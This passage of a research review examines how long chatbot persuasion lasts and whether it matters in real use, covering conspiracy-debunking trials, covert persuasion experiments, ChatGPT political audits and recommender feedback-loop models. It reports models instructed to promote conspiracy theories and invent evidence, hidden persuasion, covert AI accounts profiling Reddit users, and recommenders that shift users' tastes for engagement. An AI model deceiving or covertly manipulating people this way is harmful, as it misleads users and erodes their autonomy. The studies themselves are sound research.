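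This method needs fewer people than comparing the groups. In the researchers' simulations, it detected a lasting effect in 85% of settings, while comparing the groups did so in 41%. But it can mistake careless answers for lasting persuasion. Suppose a woman's support for Harris is steady at 50, but she puts the slider at 46 before the chat and at 50 both times afterwards. She seems to have moved 4 points and kept all 4. If everyone's answers varied at random like this and the chat changed nobody, the slope would be nearly one half, even after adjusting for people's starting answers as Lin and colleagues did. Their simulations assume that the answers before and just after the chat have no such random variation.

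Comparing the groups at the follow-up avoids this problem. By that comparison, 26% of the effect remained, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. The vote choice results show how noisy the follow-up was. The effect on the share of people choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points immediately and 3.0 a month later, while the effect on the share choosing Trump fell from 2.2 points to zero. Lin and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and there is no obvious reason why one effect would last and the other vanish, so chance probably explains much of the difference.

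### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found a much more durable effect in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, based on experiments with 2,190 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of messages, while a control group talked to the model about something else. The conversations lowered belief by about 20% of its starting level.

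The effect had not shrunk two months later. It also appeared among people whose belief was important to their identity. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false. The conversations didn't reduce belief in conspiracies that really happened, which suggests that the model wasn't simply making people doubt everything.

Theories about aliens or the Kennedy assassination have attracted decades of rebuttals, which the model could draw on. So researchers from Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon tested a similar chatbot on events only days old. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes their two experiments, which followed the attempt to kill Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 1,514 participants were Americans who held a conspiratorial belief about one of the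 events. Talking with the chatbot for about seven minutes lowered their confidence in that belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with a chat about cats and dogs. A fact sheet with 15 cited facts had only a fifth to a seventh of that effect.

The later surveys in these experiments asked about new events, so they don't measure how long the change in the original belief lasted. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the chatbot had about half the odds of other participants of believing that the public would never learn the truth about it. For example, if 40% of the other participants believed this, 25% of those who had talked to the chatbot would. The chatbot had warned people against jumping to conclusions when little was known about an event, and some of them may have remembered that advice. A similar follow-up after the Kirk experiment was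 less conclusive.

### Talking people into them

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory. With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points from an average of 55, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The standard GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and had similar effects. Belief fell by at least 40 points for 16% of people and rose by that much for 7%.

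In the first experiment, some participants heard the AI argue for a theory. The researchers later told them all that the AI had misled them, and had them talk to another copy of the model, which rebutted the false claims. The participants' belief fell by 19.2 points and ended about 6 points below where it had started. With the standard GPT-4o, belief ended 3 points below its starting level. One participant in that experiment, who was unsure whether the government used aircraft trails to control people's behaviour, rated the theory at 49 before the chat, 99 after it and 10 after the correction.

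The correction came immediately after the first conversation, so the result shows that a second conversation can undo a new false belief, but not how long the belief would have lasted without correction. Leaving people misled for two months to find out would be hard to justify. It will therefore be harder to measure how long harmful persuasion lasts than how long helpful persuasion does.

Preventing false beliefs may be easier than correcting them. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, conversations meant to promote a conspiracy theory raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while arguing against one worked about as well as before. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't argue for it, and often argued against it. But selectively chosen true statements could still mislead people.

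In a further experiment, researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories they promoted by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude raised belief the most, although only 41% of its claims were false, compared with more than 80% of Grok's and Gemini's. This fits the evidence that false claims persuade people mainly by adding to the number of claims.

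The newer models changed what people said they would post online much more when arguing against a theory than when arguing for it. After conversations against a theory, the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After conversations in favour, that proportion rose by less than 9 points with every model, and none of the increases was significant. People may be more cautious about what they say in public than about what they tell a survey.

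### One to two months later

In the *Science* experiments on British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o lasted at least a month. They calculated this only from people who answered both surveys, so a change in who took part can't explain the decline. The conversations initially moved people about 9 points, so 3 or 4 points remained after a month.

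In the other study, *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had 1,108 Americans talk to an AI about immigration or, in the control group, about smartphones. In the immigration conversations, the AI used *deep canvassing*, a method campaigners developed for doorstep conversations, in which they ask about people's own experiences and share stories. Prejudice fell by 0.12 SD immediately and was still 2.56 points lower on a 0 to 100 scale five weeks later, in the middle of the 2024 election.

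Those two figures are in different units, so calculating how much of the effect lasted requires the standard deviation of the answers. If it was 25 points, the immediate effect was 3 points and 85% of it remained. If it was 30 points, 71% remained. Sampling error adds more uncertainty than the choice of standard deviation, since the data are compatible with a later effect of about 0.8 to 4.3 points.

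| Study | Subject | Time to follow-up | Share who came back | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Conspiracy theories people believed | 2 months | – | About 100% |
| Costello and colleagues, deep canvassing | Prejudice toward undocumented immigrants | 5 weeks | – | Roughly 70 to 85%, very uncertain |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British political issues | 1 month | – | 36 to 42% |
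| Lin and colleagues | Harris and Trump | Over a month | 84% | 26% comparing groups, 34% from the slope |
| Walter | Aid to Ukraine | 29 days on average | 70% | Significant, no percentage |
| Chatbot tests described by New Atlas | Theories about breaking news | 2 months | – | Later surveys asked about new events |

### Advertisements and doorsteps

The effects of political advertising seem to fade faster than the effects of these conversations. In the two campaign experiments with a follow-up that Kalla and Broockman reviewed, one on television advertising and one on a mailing, the effect had fallen to about zero by the follow-up. But both took place during real campaigns, when the other side was also trying to reach the same voters.

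Some conversations between people have had longer-lasting effects. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla report that a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In these "deep canvassing" conversations, canvassers asked voters to recall a time when other people had judged them for being different. So a chatbot's persuasion isn't unusually durable for a conversation. The study of an AI version of deep canvassing followed participants for only about a third as long.

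A conversation takes longer than a campaign advertisement and responds to what the person says. Among the chatbot studies, the experiment on Harris and Trump is the closest to campaign advertising, and it also had the least retention.

### Why some changes last

One explanation is that people remember particular facts. Suppose a woman thinks the moon landing took place in a studio because the flag seems to wave in the photographs, and a chatbot tells her that a rod along the top held the flag out. A month later she may have forgotten most of the conversation but still remember the rod. A general fact sheet might never mention the flag, which could explain why the fact sheet on breaking news had so little effect.

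The deep-canvassing experiment is evidence that facts aren't necessary to change attitudes. When Costello and colleagues analysed its transcripts, attitudes changed most after exchanges in which the AI told a concrete story about an immigrant to someone who had no such experience. Purely informational exchanges didn't predict change. These links are correlational, and the study can't show whether the people who heard the stories remembered them five weeks later.

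People's existing views may also matter. Someone who has barely thought about a policy has no firm earlier view to return to, while someone who has followed Donald Trump for ten years has many reasons for her old view and will remember them. This fits the estimates that more of the persuasive effect lasted for British issues than for American candidates, although they are too uncertain to establish a difference. It doesn't explain the conspiracy results, because even people deeply attached to their theory were still less convinced of it after two months.

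What people hear afterwards could explain more of the pattern. A voter who talks to a chatbot in September goes back to a campaign that keeps reminding her why she disagreed with the chatbot. A woman who has given up the studio theory goes back to newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias that agree with the chatbot. If a chatbot had instead talked her into the theory, she would hear mostly contrary evidence, so false beliefs may not last as long as corrections do.

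Because the experiments differ in subject, participants and model, they can't separate these explanations. To test the role of later arguments, researchers could send a random half of participants a weekly message arguing for the other side and compare how much of the change of mind lasts in each half.

### Beyond two months

None of these chatbot studies followed people for longer than about two months, so any figure for a year would be a guess. The studies also didn't bring people back for several persuasive conversations over the following weeks, or have them return later to talk to a chatbot arguing the opposite side. The corrections by Costello and colleagues come closest to an opposing conversation, but people received them in the same session, knowing that the AI had misled them.

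The conspiracy and deep-canvassing results support the cumulative influence view most, because that view depends on effects that last. The result on British issues also supports it, since an effect of 3 or 4 points after a month is larger than some experiments on political messages find within minutes. Lasting effects also make a chatbot that corrects mistakes more valuable, so durable influence isn't necessarily harmful.

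The candidate experiment supports the minimal effects view, because the effect was small and most of it had probably gone a month later. The corrections also support this view if people outside an experiment later hear the other side, as the participants did. But they may not hear it, because it is harder for opponents to rebut a chatbot's answer in a private conversation than an advertisement they can watch.

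The measurement-limits view doesn't easily explain the results of Walter's disguised survey, because people took it a month after the chat and had little reason to please a researcher they didn't recognise. It fits the corrected participants better. Their average belief went from 55 to about 69 and then to about 49 in a single session. They may have revised their opinion twice, or many of them may have given answers that reflected whatever they had just read. A disguised survey a month after the correction would show where their beliefs had settled.

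## Whether effects found in experiments appear in ordinary use

In most chatbot experiments, people discuss a political issue for several minutes because a researcher pays them to. At home, someone might use a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet or plan dinners and not mention politics for a month. David Rand, a senior researcher on the Harris and Trump study, says in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about one American participant in 25 switched candidates after the conversation, but he cautions that voting intentions aren't the same as votes.

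### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

The best test so far is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot built to argue covertly against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

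Eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The third group makes the small effect easier to interpret. The open conversation did change opinions, so these people could be persuaded on this policy and the survey could detect it. The 21-point shift is also close to the 20 points by which chatbots moved opinions on college tuition in the survey experiments by Chen and colleagues, so weeks of ordinary chatbot use don't seem to have made people harder to persuade.

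The true hidden effect could be zero or close to 0.1 SD. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.05 to 0.09 SD, depending on how well people's earlier answers predict their later ones.

Timing and politeness may also account for part of the tenfold gap. If people in the third group answered the survey right after the open conversation, some of their shift would have faded within weeks, and some may have been deference to a chatbot with an obvious aim. De Quidt and colleagues put such deference at no more than about 0.13 SD, and subtracting that would leave 0.23 SD. If a third of this lasted a month, as in the Harris and Trump study, about 0.08 SD would remain. That is more than twice the effect of the hidden arguments, but the margin of error is wide enough that the two could be equal. So the experiment is strong evidence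 that hidden arguments have much less effect than a survey taken straight after a persuasive chat would suggest, but weaker evidence about whether hidden arguments or open persuasion has more effect a month later.

### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The average of 0.034 SD depends on how often people brought up the policy, how persuasive the chatbot's replies about it were, and whether people took notice of them.

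People may hardly ever have brought up the economic policy. We would expect an average effect of 0.034 SD if only about 9% of users got one hidden argument and it worked as well as an open conversation (0.09 × 0.36 ≈ 0.03). A share that low would not be surprising for a single policy over eight weeks. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming relatively little political news even with widespread AI use, which would make opinion hard to move on a large scale.

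*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers had people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day for 28 days and assigned some of them personal topics. It reports that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. But because the trial used daily reminders and assigned topics, it is closer to a survey experiment than to ordinary use.

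The arguments may also have been weak. If the policy was rent control and a woman asked for help with a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler, the chatbot could slip in a sentence about how rent caps reduce the supply of flats, but fourteen minutes of argument would look odd.

The evidence on how much this matters is indirect. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several versions of a chatbot that argues people out of conspiracy theories. When told to be as brief as it could while still persuading, the chatbot wrote about half as many words and made about a third fewer claims, with no credible loss of effect. It also worked about as well when people knew in advance that it would try to persuade them, so admitting the aim may not weaken persuasion much. The effect shrank sharply only when the chatbot couldn't use evidence and reasoned counterargument. This suggests that a short hidden argument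 might work if it contained facts, and fail if the chatbot only tilted its wording. However, people in that study had come to talk about a theory they believed, so the results may not apply to the woman with the broken boiler, who hadn't come to talk about housing policy.

Alternatively, people may have skimmed past the arguments to get to the part they needed. The experiments with writing assistants are evidence against this, because the suggestions shifted people's views while they were busy writing an essay, and few of them noticed any bias. But the essay was about the same issue as the suggestions, so these people were already thinking about it.

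The explanations differ in what they imply about future systems.

| If the main cause was | Would more political conversation raise the effect? | Would a more persuasive model raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Little exposure | Yes | Only among the few who bring up the topic |
| Weak arguments | A little | Yes |
| Inattention | A little | Probably not |

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. For people who use chatbots as his participants did, that holds whichever explanation is right. If the explanation is limited exposure, though, the conclusion doesn't cover people who talk politics with a chatbot every night or in the week before an election. It also doesn't cover chatbots that bring up politics themselves, since Kalla's waited for the user to do so.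 If the arguments were weak, a better model might overturn the conclusion. The conclusion would be most secure if participants weren't paying attention.

Comparing people who raised the policy with the modified chatbot to people who raised it with the unmodified one would show how much the hidden arguments persuade those who actually receive them. Some people in the unmodified group must have raised the policy too, and the hidden arguments can't have influenced whether someone raised it for the first time. Comparing people who raised it often with people who never did would be much less useful, because the two groups may already have differed in other ways.

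### Reaching voters before persuading them

Researchers have put numbers on Simon's first obstacle, getting people's attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, split persuasion into two steps that they take from Zaller. A voter has to *receive* a message before she can *accept* it. Survey experiments measure only acceptance, since the researchers make sure that everyone in the treated group receives the message. In an election, both steps matter:

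average effect on all voters = share reached × average effect on those reached

Suppose 5% of voters talk to a campaign's chatbot, and it moves each of them 3 points toward the candidate. The average effect across all voters is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 points. Doubling either the chatbot's persuasiveness or its reach would raise this to 0.3 points. An advertisement that moved each viewer 0.25 points would have the same average effect as the original chatbot if 60% of voters saw it.

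The 3-point effect also has to hold for the 5% who choose to talk, and a survey experiment doesn't measure the effect on that group. People who answer a campaign's invitation may be unusually interested in politics and have firmer views than paid survey participants, or they may be unusually open to the candidate.

Chen and colleagues tried to measure what share of people a chatbot would reach by running an advertisement on Meta, Facebook's parent company, that offered people $1 to talk to one. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. In their survey experiment, a chatbot had raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points five weeks later. If the 73 Meta users also shifted by 5 points, the campaign changed the mind of about one person for every 2,300 who saw the advertisement. At the same rate, showing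 it to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 votes, which could decide a close state but would have little effect on the national total.

Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This comparison is shaky because it assumes that the chatbot would keep its whole effect in the real world, while the advertisement would keep only 1% of the effect it had in a survey experiment. That 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%. With the median, the advertisement's real-world effect is 0.7 percentage points instead of 0.05. At 5 cents a view, each persuaded voter then costs about $7, far less than with the chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated advertisements and overestimated chatbots.

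Their chatbots were also only about as persuasive as the advertisements, while newer models have been more persuasive. This improvement raises the second number in the formula, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to start a conversation.

In the 2026 midterms, a few American campaigns used AI chatbots to start text conversations with voters. According to a CBS News report cited in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), one campaign got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and 10 to 20% of those who replied kept texting for an hour or more. That is only two or three in every 1,000 voters targeted. Even if everyone who replied moved by 10 points, the average effect across all targeted voters would be 0.17 points.

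Some voters may also resent machines that text them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion would miss this because it doesn't examine whether people think such outreach is legitimate.

### What ChatGPT tells its own users

According to researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, writing on the CITP Blog, the share of American adults who have used AI for election-related information ranges from 8% in a Pew Research survey to 40% in one by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, depending on the question. If a chatbot moved all of these people by 3 points, the average effect across all adults would be 0.24 points with the first figure and 1.2 points with the second. Both figures may undercount people who come across AI summaries in search engines, which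 65% of Americans say they do at least sometimes.

The Princeton researchers also audited what ChatGPT tells such people. In the last four days before the midterms, 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent the same political questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. The extension sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on, which let it draw on the user's past conversations, and twice with it off. Because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, the researchers used the repeats to measure how much answers differ by chance. Two other language models, with no indication of which answers had used memory, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

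With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 SD on average, or less than a tenth of a point on that scale. In 19% of comparisons, turning memory on shifted the answer toward the user's party by a point or more, and in 14% it shifted the answer the other way by that much. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

The researchers repeated the audit about a week after the election with 167 users in the same states. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports a slightly weaker lean toward the user's party (0.08 SD), which was no longer significant (p = 0.07). But when people asked whom they *should have* voted for, given their main concern, ChatGPT now named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. It did so 17 times with memory and 17 times without. The researchers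 can't tell whether ChatGPT had become less cautious because the election was over or because the questions were in the past tense.

These audits measure only the models' answers, so they don't show that anyone's opinions changed. The judges may also have political leanings, but this matters less because the researchers compared answers with and without memory, and a constant lean would affect both equally.

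A chatbot that leans toward the user's own party will mostly reinforce what she already thinks, which fits Klapper's minimal effects view of mass media. Such a chatbot could also push the parties further apart, and before the election the memory setting widened by 0.19 SD the gap between the answers that Democrats and Republicans got.

The audits also roughly indicate how often people discuss politics with ChatGPT. At the end of each session, participants asked ChatGPT what it could tell about them from their past conversations. Its answers mentioned politics, elections or government for 41% of participants before the election and 50% after it. These participants had volunteered for a political study in swing states, and the figures cover any political subject in their whole ChatGPT history. The share of people who would raise one particular economic policy in eight weeks is probably much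 lower, so limited exposure is a likely reason for Kalla's small effect.

### The argument from missing persuasion

Nine days before Kalla's paper appeared, Tadepalli argued that persuasion in experiments doesn't carry over to the real world. He reasoned that if every campaign and intelligence agency can now use a superhuman persuader, we should see the results somewhere.

His main example is the midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, and many operations had ChatGPT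 write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Like Simon, Tadepalli points out that people in experiments have already agreed to pay attention. He adds that they tend to trust the AI by default and probably don't hold their views very strongly.

However, most of his evidence from outside the experiments couldn't detect a moderate effect. An election has no control group. Republicans may have spent heavily because they expected to lose, and they might have lost by more without the advertisements. A four-point polling error has many possible causes and could easily hide a one-point effect. An AI-generated video also differs from a conversation, and there was little reason to expect it to work better than other advertisements, which hardly move voters in presidential races either. OpenAI can report only the influence operations it catches, and successful ones might be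 harder to catch.

Not seeing an effect is evidence against it only if somebody would have noticed it. Tadepalli is right about large effects, because if chatbots were moving a tenth of the electorate, it would probably have shown up in polls or results by now. But nobody would notice an effect of 0.15 percentage points. A randomised experiment would need nearly 1.8 million people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small in how people vote. Kalla's experiment, which had a control group and found little effect, is better evidence than anything in Tadepalli's list, but it tested only one policy and one way of hiding the arguments.

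Field experiments on hidden persuasion also raise the question of consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, some tailored to the age, gender and politics that the AI had inferred from users' posting histories. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), moderators and users objected to the fabricated identities and the profiling without consent, Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong", and the preprint was taken down.

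The forum experiment's results are a poor basis for any claim about persuasion in ordinary use. Even sound results would have been hard to generalise, because people on that forum ask strangers to change their minds, whereas elsewhere a persuasive message must first reach people who haven't asked for it. An AI company could find millions of participants among its own users, but if it hid the persuasion, it would face the same objection to experimenting on people without their knowledge.

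## Whether small effects add up

Kalla's hidden arguments moved opinion very little in eight weeks, but people use feeds and chatbots for years. Whether small shifts add up depends largely on how much of each shift remains when the next one occurs.

### Repeated exposure

Call the immediate shift from one exposure s, and the share of it that remains at the next exposure r. An exposure might be a conversation with a chatbot that favours rent control. The first conversation leaves a woman s points above where she would otherwise be. By the second, rs points are left, and the conversation adds another s, so she is at s + rs. After the third she is at s + rs + r²s. As long as r is below 1, the total approaches a limit:

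level just after each exposure = s ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose one conversation with a language model moves a voter 3 points on a 100-point scale, and a third of that shift remains after a month, which is roughly what Lin and colleagues found for Harris and Trump. If she has one conversation a month and each adds 3 points, her total shift is 3 points after the first, 4 after the second and 4.3 after the third, and it levels off at 4.5. A year of monthly conversations therefore moves her only 50% further than one conversation does.

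With one conversation a week, much less of the effect fades in between. If it fades by the same proportion every day, 78% remains after a week and her total shift levels off at about 13 points. With one conversation a day, the formula gives 83 points, enough to turn almost any opponent of rent control into a supporter. That is not believable, so the effects must stop simply adding up at some point as conversations become more frequent.

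The effect also builds up quickly. With weekly conversations, she reaches 87% of her final level by the eighth conversation, and with monthly ones she reaches 89% by the second. If effects fade this way, an eight-week experiment is long enough to show most of the accumulation, and years of further chatbot use would add little.

Three changes to the assumptions make a large difference. One is diminishing returns, because the tenth conversation mostly repeats arguments from the first nine. Suppose conversations can move her at most 10 points in total, and each covers 30% of the remaining distance. The first still moves her 3 points, but each later one moves her less than the one before.

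She may also hear arguments against rent control. If an equally strong conversation against it falls halfway between each pair of conversations in favour, much of each shift cancels out.

Finally, 2 of the 3 points may fade within days while 1 remains permanently. The table shows where she would be after a year under each assumption, measured just after a conversation in favour.

| Assumption | One conversation a month | One a week |
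|---|---|---|
| Effects fade steadily and add up | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| The same, with a ceiling of 10 points | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| The same as the first row, with opposing conversations in between | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Two points fade within days and one never fades | 14 | 54 |

In every row, a single conversation moves her 3 points, of which 1 would remain a month later, so one follow-up after one conversation can't show which row is right. The 54 points are no more believable than the 83, so if part of each shift is permanent, later conversations must also add less. But even a small permanent part would make an eight-week experiment a poor guide to ten years of use.

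### A rule, a recommender and a loop

No one has followed people through years of recommendations with a proper control group, so researchers simulate the process. In these simulations, a recommender chooses items, and an *update rule* specifies how a user's preferences change after she sees each one. The two form a *feedback loop*, because her response affects what the recommender shows next, and that changes her preferences again. Chaney and colleagues kept tastes fixed in their simulations of algorithmic confounding, so only users' choices could change.

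Suppose a listener's taste is at 0 on a line, with jazz at 10 and metal at −10. A service plays her jazz again and again. Here are three possible update rules:

- *Fixed step*: each jazz track moves her 1 point toward jazz, however far she has already come.
- *Pull toward the item*: each track moves her a tenth of the remaining distance to 10.
- *Pull both ways*: each track does the same, but she also slips back by 5% of the distance she has moved from her old taste.

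| Jazz tracks played | Fixed step | Pull toward the item | Pull both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.90 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.71 | 2.57 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.44 | 3.19 |
| 20 | 20 | 8.78 | 6.41 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 6.67 |

After four tracks, the three cases would be hard to tell apart in a survey. After 100 tracks, she is either a moderate jazz fan, a complete one, or someone whose interest has gone far beyond jazz. The last column uses the accumulation formula with s = 1 and r = 0.85.

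A feedback loop can turn a chance recommendation into a lasting preference. Suppose a music service knows nothing about a listener who likes jazz and metal equally. It tosses a coin to choose her first track, then plays more of whichever genre she likes better. If the first track is jazz, she comes to like jazz slightly more than metal, and the service plays her jazz from then on. If it is metal, she ends up a metal fan. If the service tossed a coin for every track, her taste would wander around the middle.

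### Interest that never stops growing

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of the fixed-step rule. Users are more likely to click on items that interest them. After each showing, interest in the item rises by a set amount if the user clicked and falls by a set amount if not, and nothing pulls it back. Jiang and colleagues prove that under broad conditions of this kind, interest in an item that the system keeps showing eventually goes to an extreme.

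They then simulated a user choosing from 100 items, shown five at a time, for 5,000 rounds. Four of the five recommenders soon narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with clicking. The fifth picked items at random, and interests still drifted outward, but more slowly. So the recommender affected how fast users reached the extremes, but the drift itself came from how the model assumed users respond. The best remedies in the model were to keep showing some items at random and to keep adding new ones, so that no item is shown forever.

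An appendix to the paper considers a simpler rule, in which the next level of interest is r times the current level plus a constant s. If r is between 0 and 1, interest settles at s ÷ (1 − r), the same limit as before. If r is above 1, interest grows without limit. In the chatbot experiments with follow-up surveys, between about a quarter and all of the effect remained at follow-up, and none found an effect that clearly grew by itself between surveys. Those experiments measured opinions rather than interest in videos, but they provide no evidence that r is above 1.

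Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, criticised that model because it treats items as unrelated, while real recommenders use a person's response to one item to predict their response to similar ones. Their own model describes each user and each item with a list of numbers and predicts how likely the user is to like the item from how well the two lists match. They assume that the user's true chance of liking the item is always a little more extreme than the prediction. If the system predicts 60%, for example, the true chance might be 62%. The system learns this and predicts 62%, but by then the true chance is 64%. This gap is largest for moderate leanings and shrinks as people's tastes become firm.

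Kalimeris and colleagues assume a user who is always a step ahead of the system, and prove that the system's description of the user then becomes more extreme in every round and never settles. This result is close to the assumption itself. Facebook (2021), where three of the researchers worked, summarised the finding as holding "for certain user behaviors". The paper also reports a large experiment on a real video recommender, in which reducing exposure to potentially objectionable videos raised engagement by up to 2%. This supports the remedy, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone's taste had drifted.

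### Tastes with a limit

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) criticise earlier models for implausibly predicting that a person's interest in one kind of content grows without limit. They built update rules from three psychological effects. *Mere exposure*, the tendency to like familiar things more, pulls preferences toward the recommended item. *Hedonic adaptation*, the tendency of feelings to return to a usual level, pulls them back. *Operant conditioning* moves people toward things that turn out better than they expected and away from things that turn out worse. They prove that under any mixture of these rules, preferences stay within limits whatever the system recommends.

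Operant conditioning produced the strangest behaviour. A recommender that always played the user's favourite did well at first, because each play was better than she expected. Once her expectations caught up, a slight disappointment pushed her away from the item. The recommender kept playing it, she liked it less each time, and she ended up bored with everything until something else happened to please her. Curmei and colleagues found no such swings in the psychological research, so they regard this as a prediction to test and possibly a fault in their formula.

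They also tried a recommender that offered only items in the direction the user's taste had just moved. With the mere exposure rule, it beat a standard recommender on both engagement and diversity of consumption, because it kept pushing the user toward new tastes. A company that judged its recommender by those two measures would choose this one, although it is designed to change what people like. More varied listening therefore doesn't prove that a service has left someone's taste unchanged.

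### Recommenders that plan ahead

Carroll and colleagues simulated users who adopt preferences they expect will be easier to satisfy, an idea from economic theory. They made users with some tastes more predictable than users with others, so a recommender could gain by moving people toward the more predictable tastes. They compared a recommender that considers only the user's next choice with one that plans for engagement over a session of ten choices. A third version added a penalty for moving users away from their starting preferences, or from those they would have developed with random recommendations.

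The table shows how much users valued the items they chose, first by the preferences they had at the time and then by the two other standards.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

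The recommender that planned ahead scored best by the usual standard, but it led people to choose items that would have been worth nothing to them by their original tastes. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to those tastes.

In some tests, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 histories of what simulated users saw and chose, without giving it the update rule. The model estimated the users' preferences almost as well as a method that was given the true rule, so their approach could work on a real company's logs. But the model has to assume how choices follow from preferences, and nobody could check its estimates against real people's true preferences. Carroll and colleagues also warn that real users probably change in more complicated ways than the simulated ones.

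### Users who choose for themselves

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) models users with fixed tastes, only a few of whom are strongly drawn to extreme topics. A user who clicked on whatever came up would end up at niche material. But when users can choose, most of them pass over extreme items, and the recommender, which learns from similar users, may then show those items less. This resembles what Hosseinmardi and colleagues found on YouTube, where real people's choices explained more than the recommendations did. But the result depends on the assumption of fixed tastes, just as the runaway interest in the other models depends on their assumptions.

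Later models let users resist more actively. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user who clicks less often each time she notices that her opinion has moved too far from where it began. Suppose each new opinion is a mixture of 40% her original opinion, 40% her previous one and 20% the recommended item. If she starts at 0, the item is at 10 and she always clicks, her opinion moves to 2, then 2.8, then 3.1, and settles at about 3.3. If she tolerates only 2.5 points of movement, she eventually stops clicking and her opinion returns to 0.

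She gives up the service's content to protect her opinion, which suits her only if she cares more about the opinion than about the entertainment. The model also doesn't let her start clicking again once she is back at 0, so she stops completely. A real person might start again, drift, notice and stop, and her opinion would go up and down.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who can steer the recommender by ignoring some items, but can't fully control herself. She decides deliberately whether to open a video, but how long she watches depends on impulse. The paper analyses how far ahead she must think to teach the system what she really wants. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025), by contrast, models a user whose confirmation bias makes her respond more favourably to items she already agrees with, and who is also influenced by her friends.

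In *Stay or Stray* (2026), the tastes of a mainstream group and a niche group stay the same, but how often each group visits changes with the system. If the niche users visit less often, the service has less data about them and may serve them worse. Its logs could then show the average user becoming more mainstream, although nobody's taste had changed.

### What human data support

The mere exposure rule has the most direct experimental support. In one advertising experiment that Curmei and colleagues describe, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products, and each extra viewing raised their rating of a product's shape by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. When the pictures drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain was only 0.03 points.

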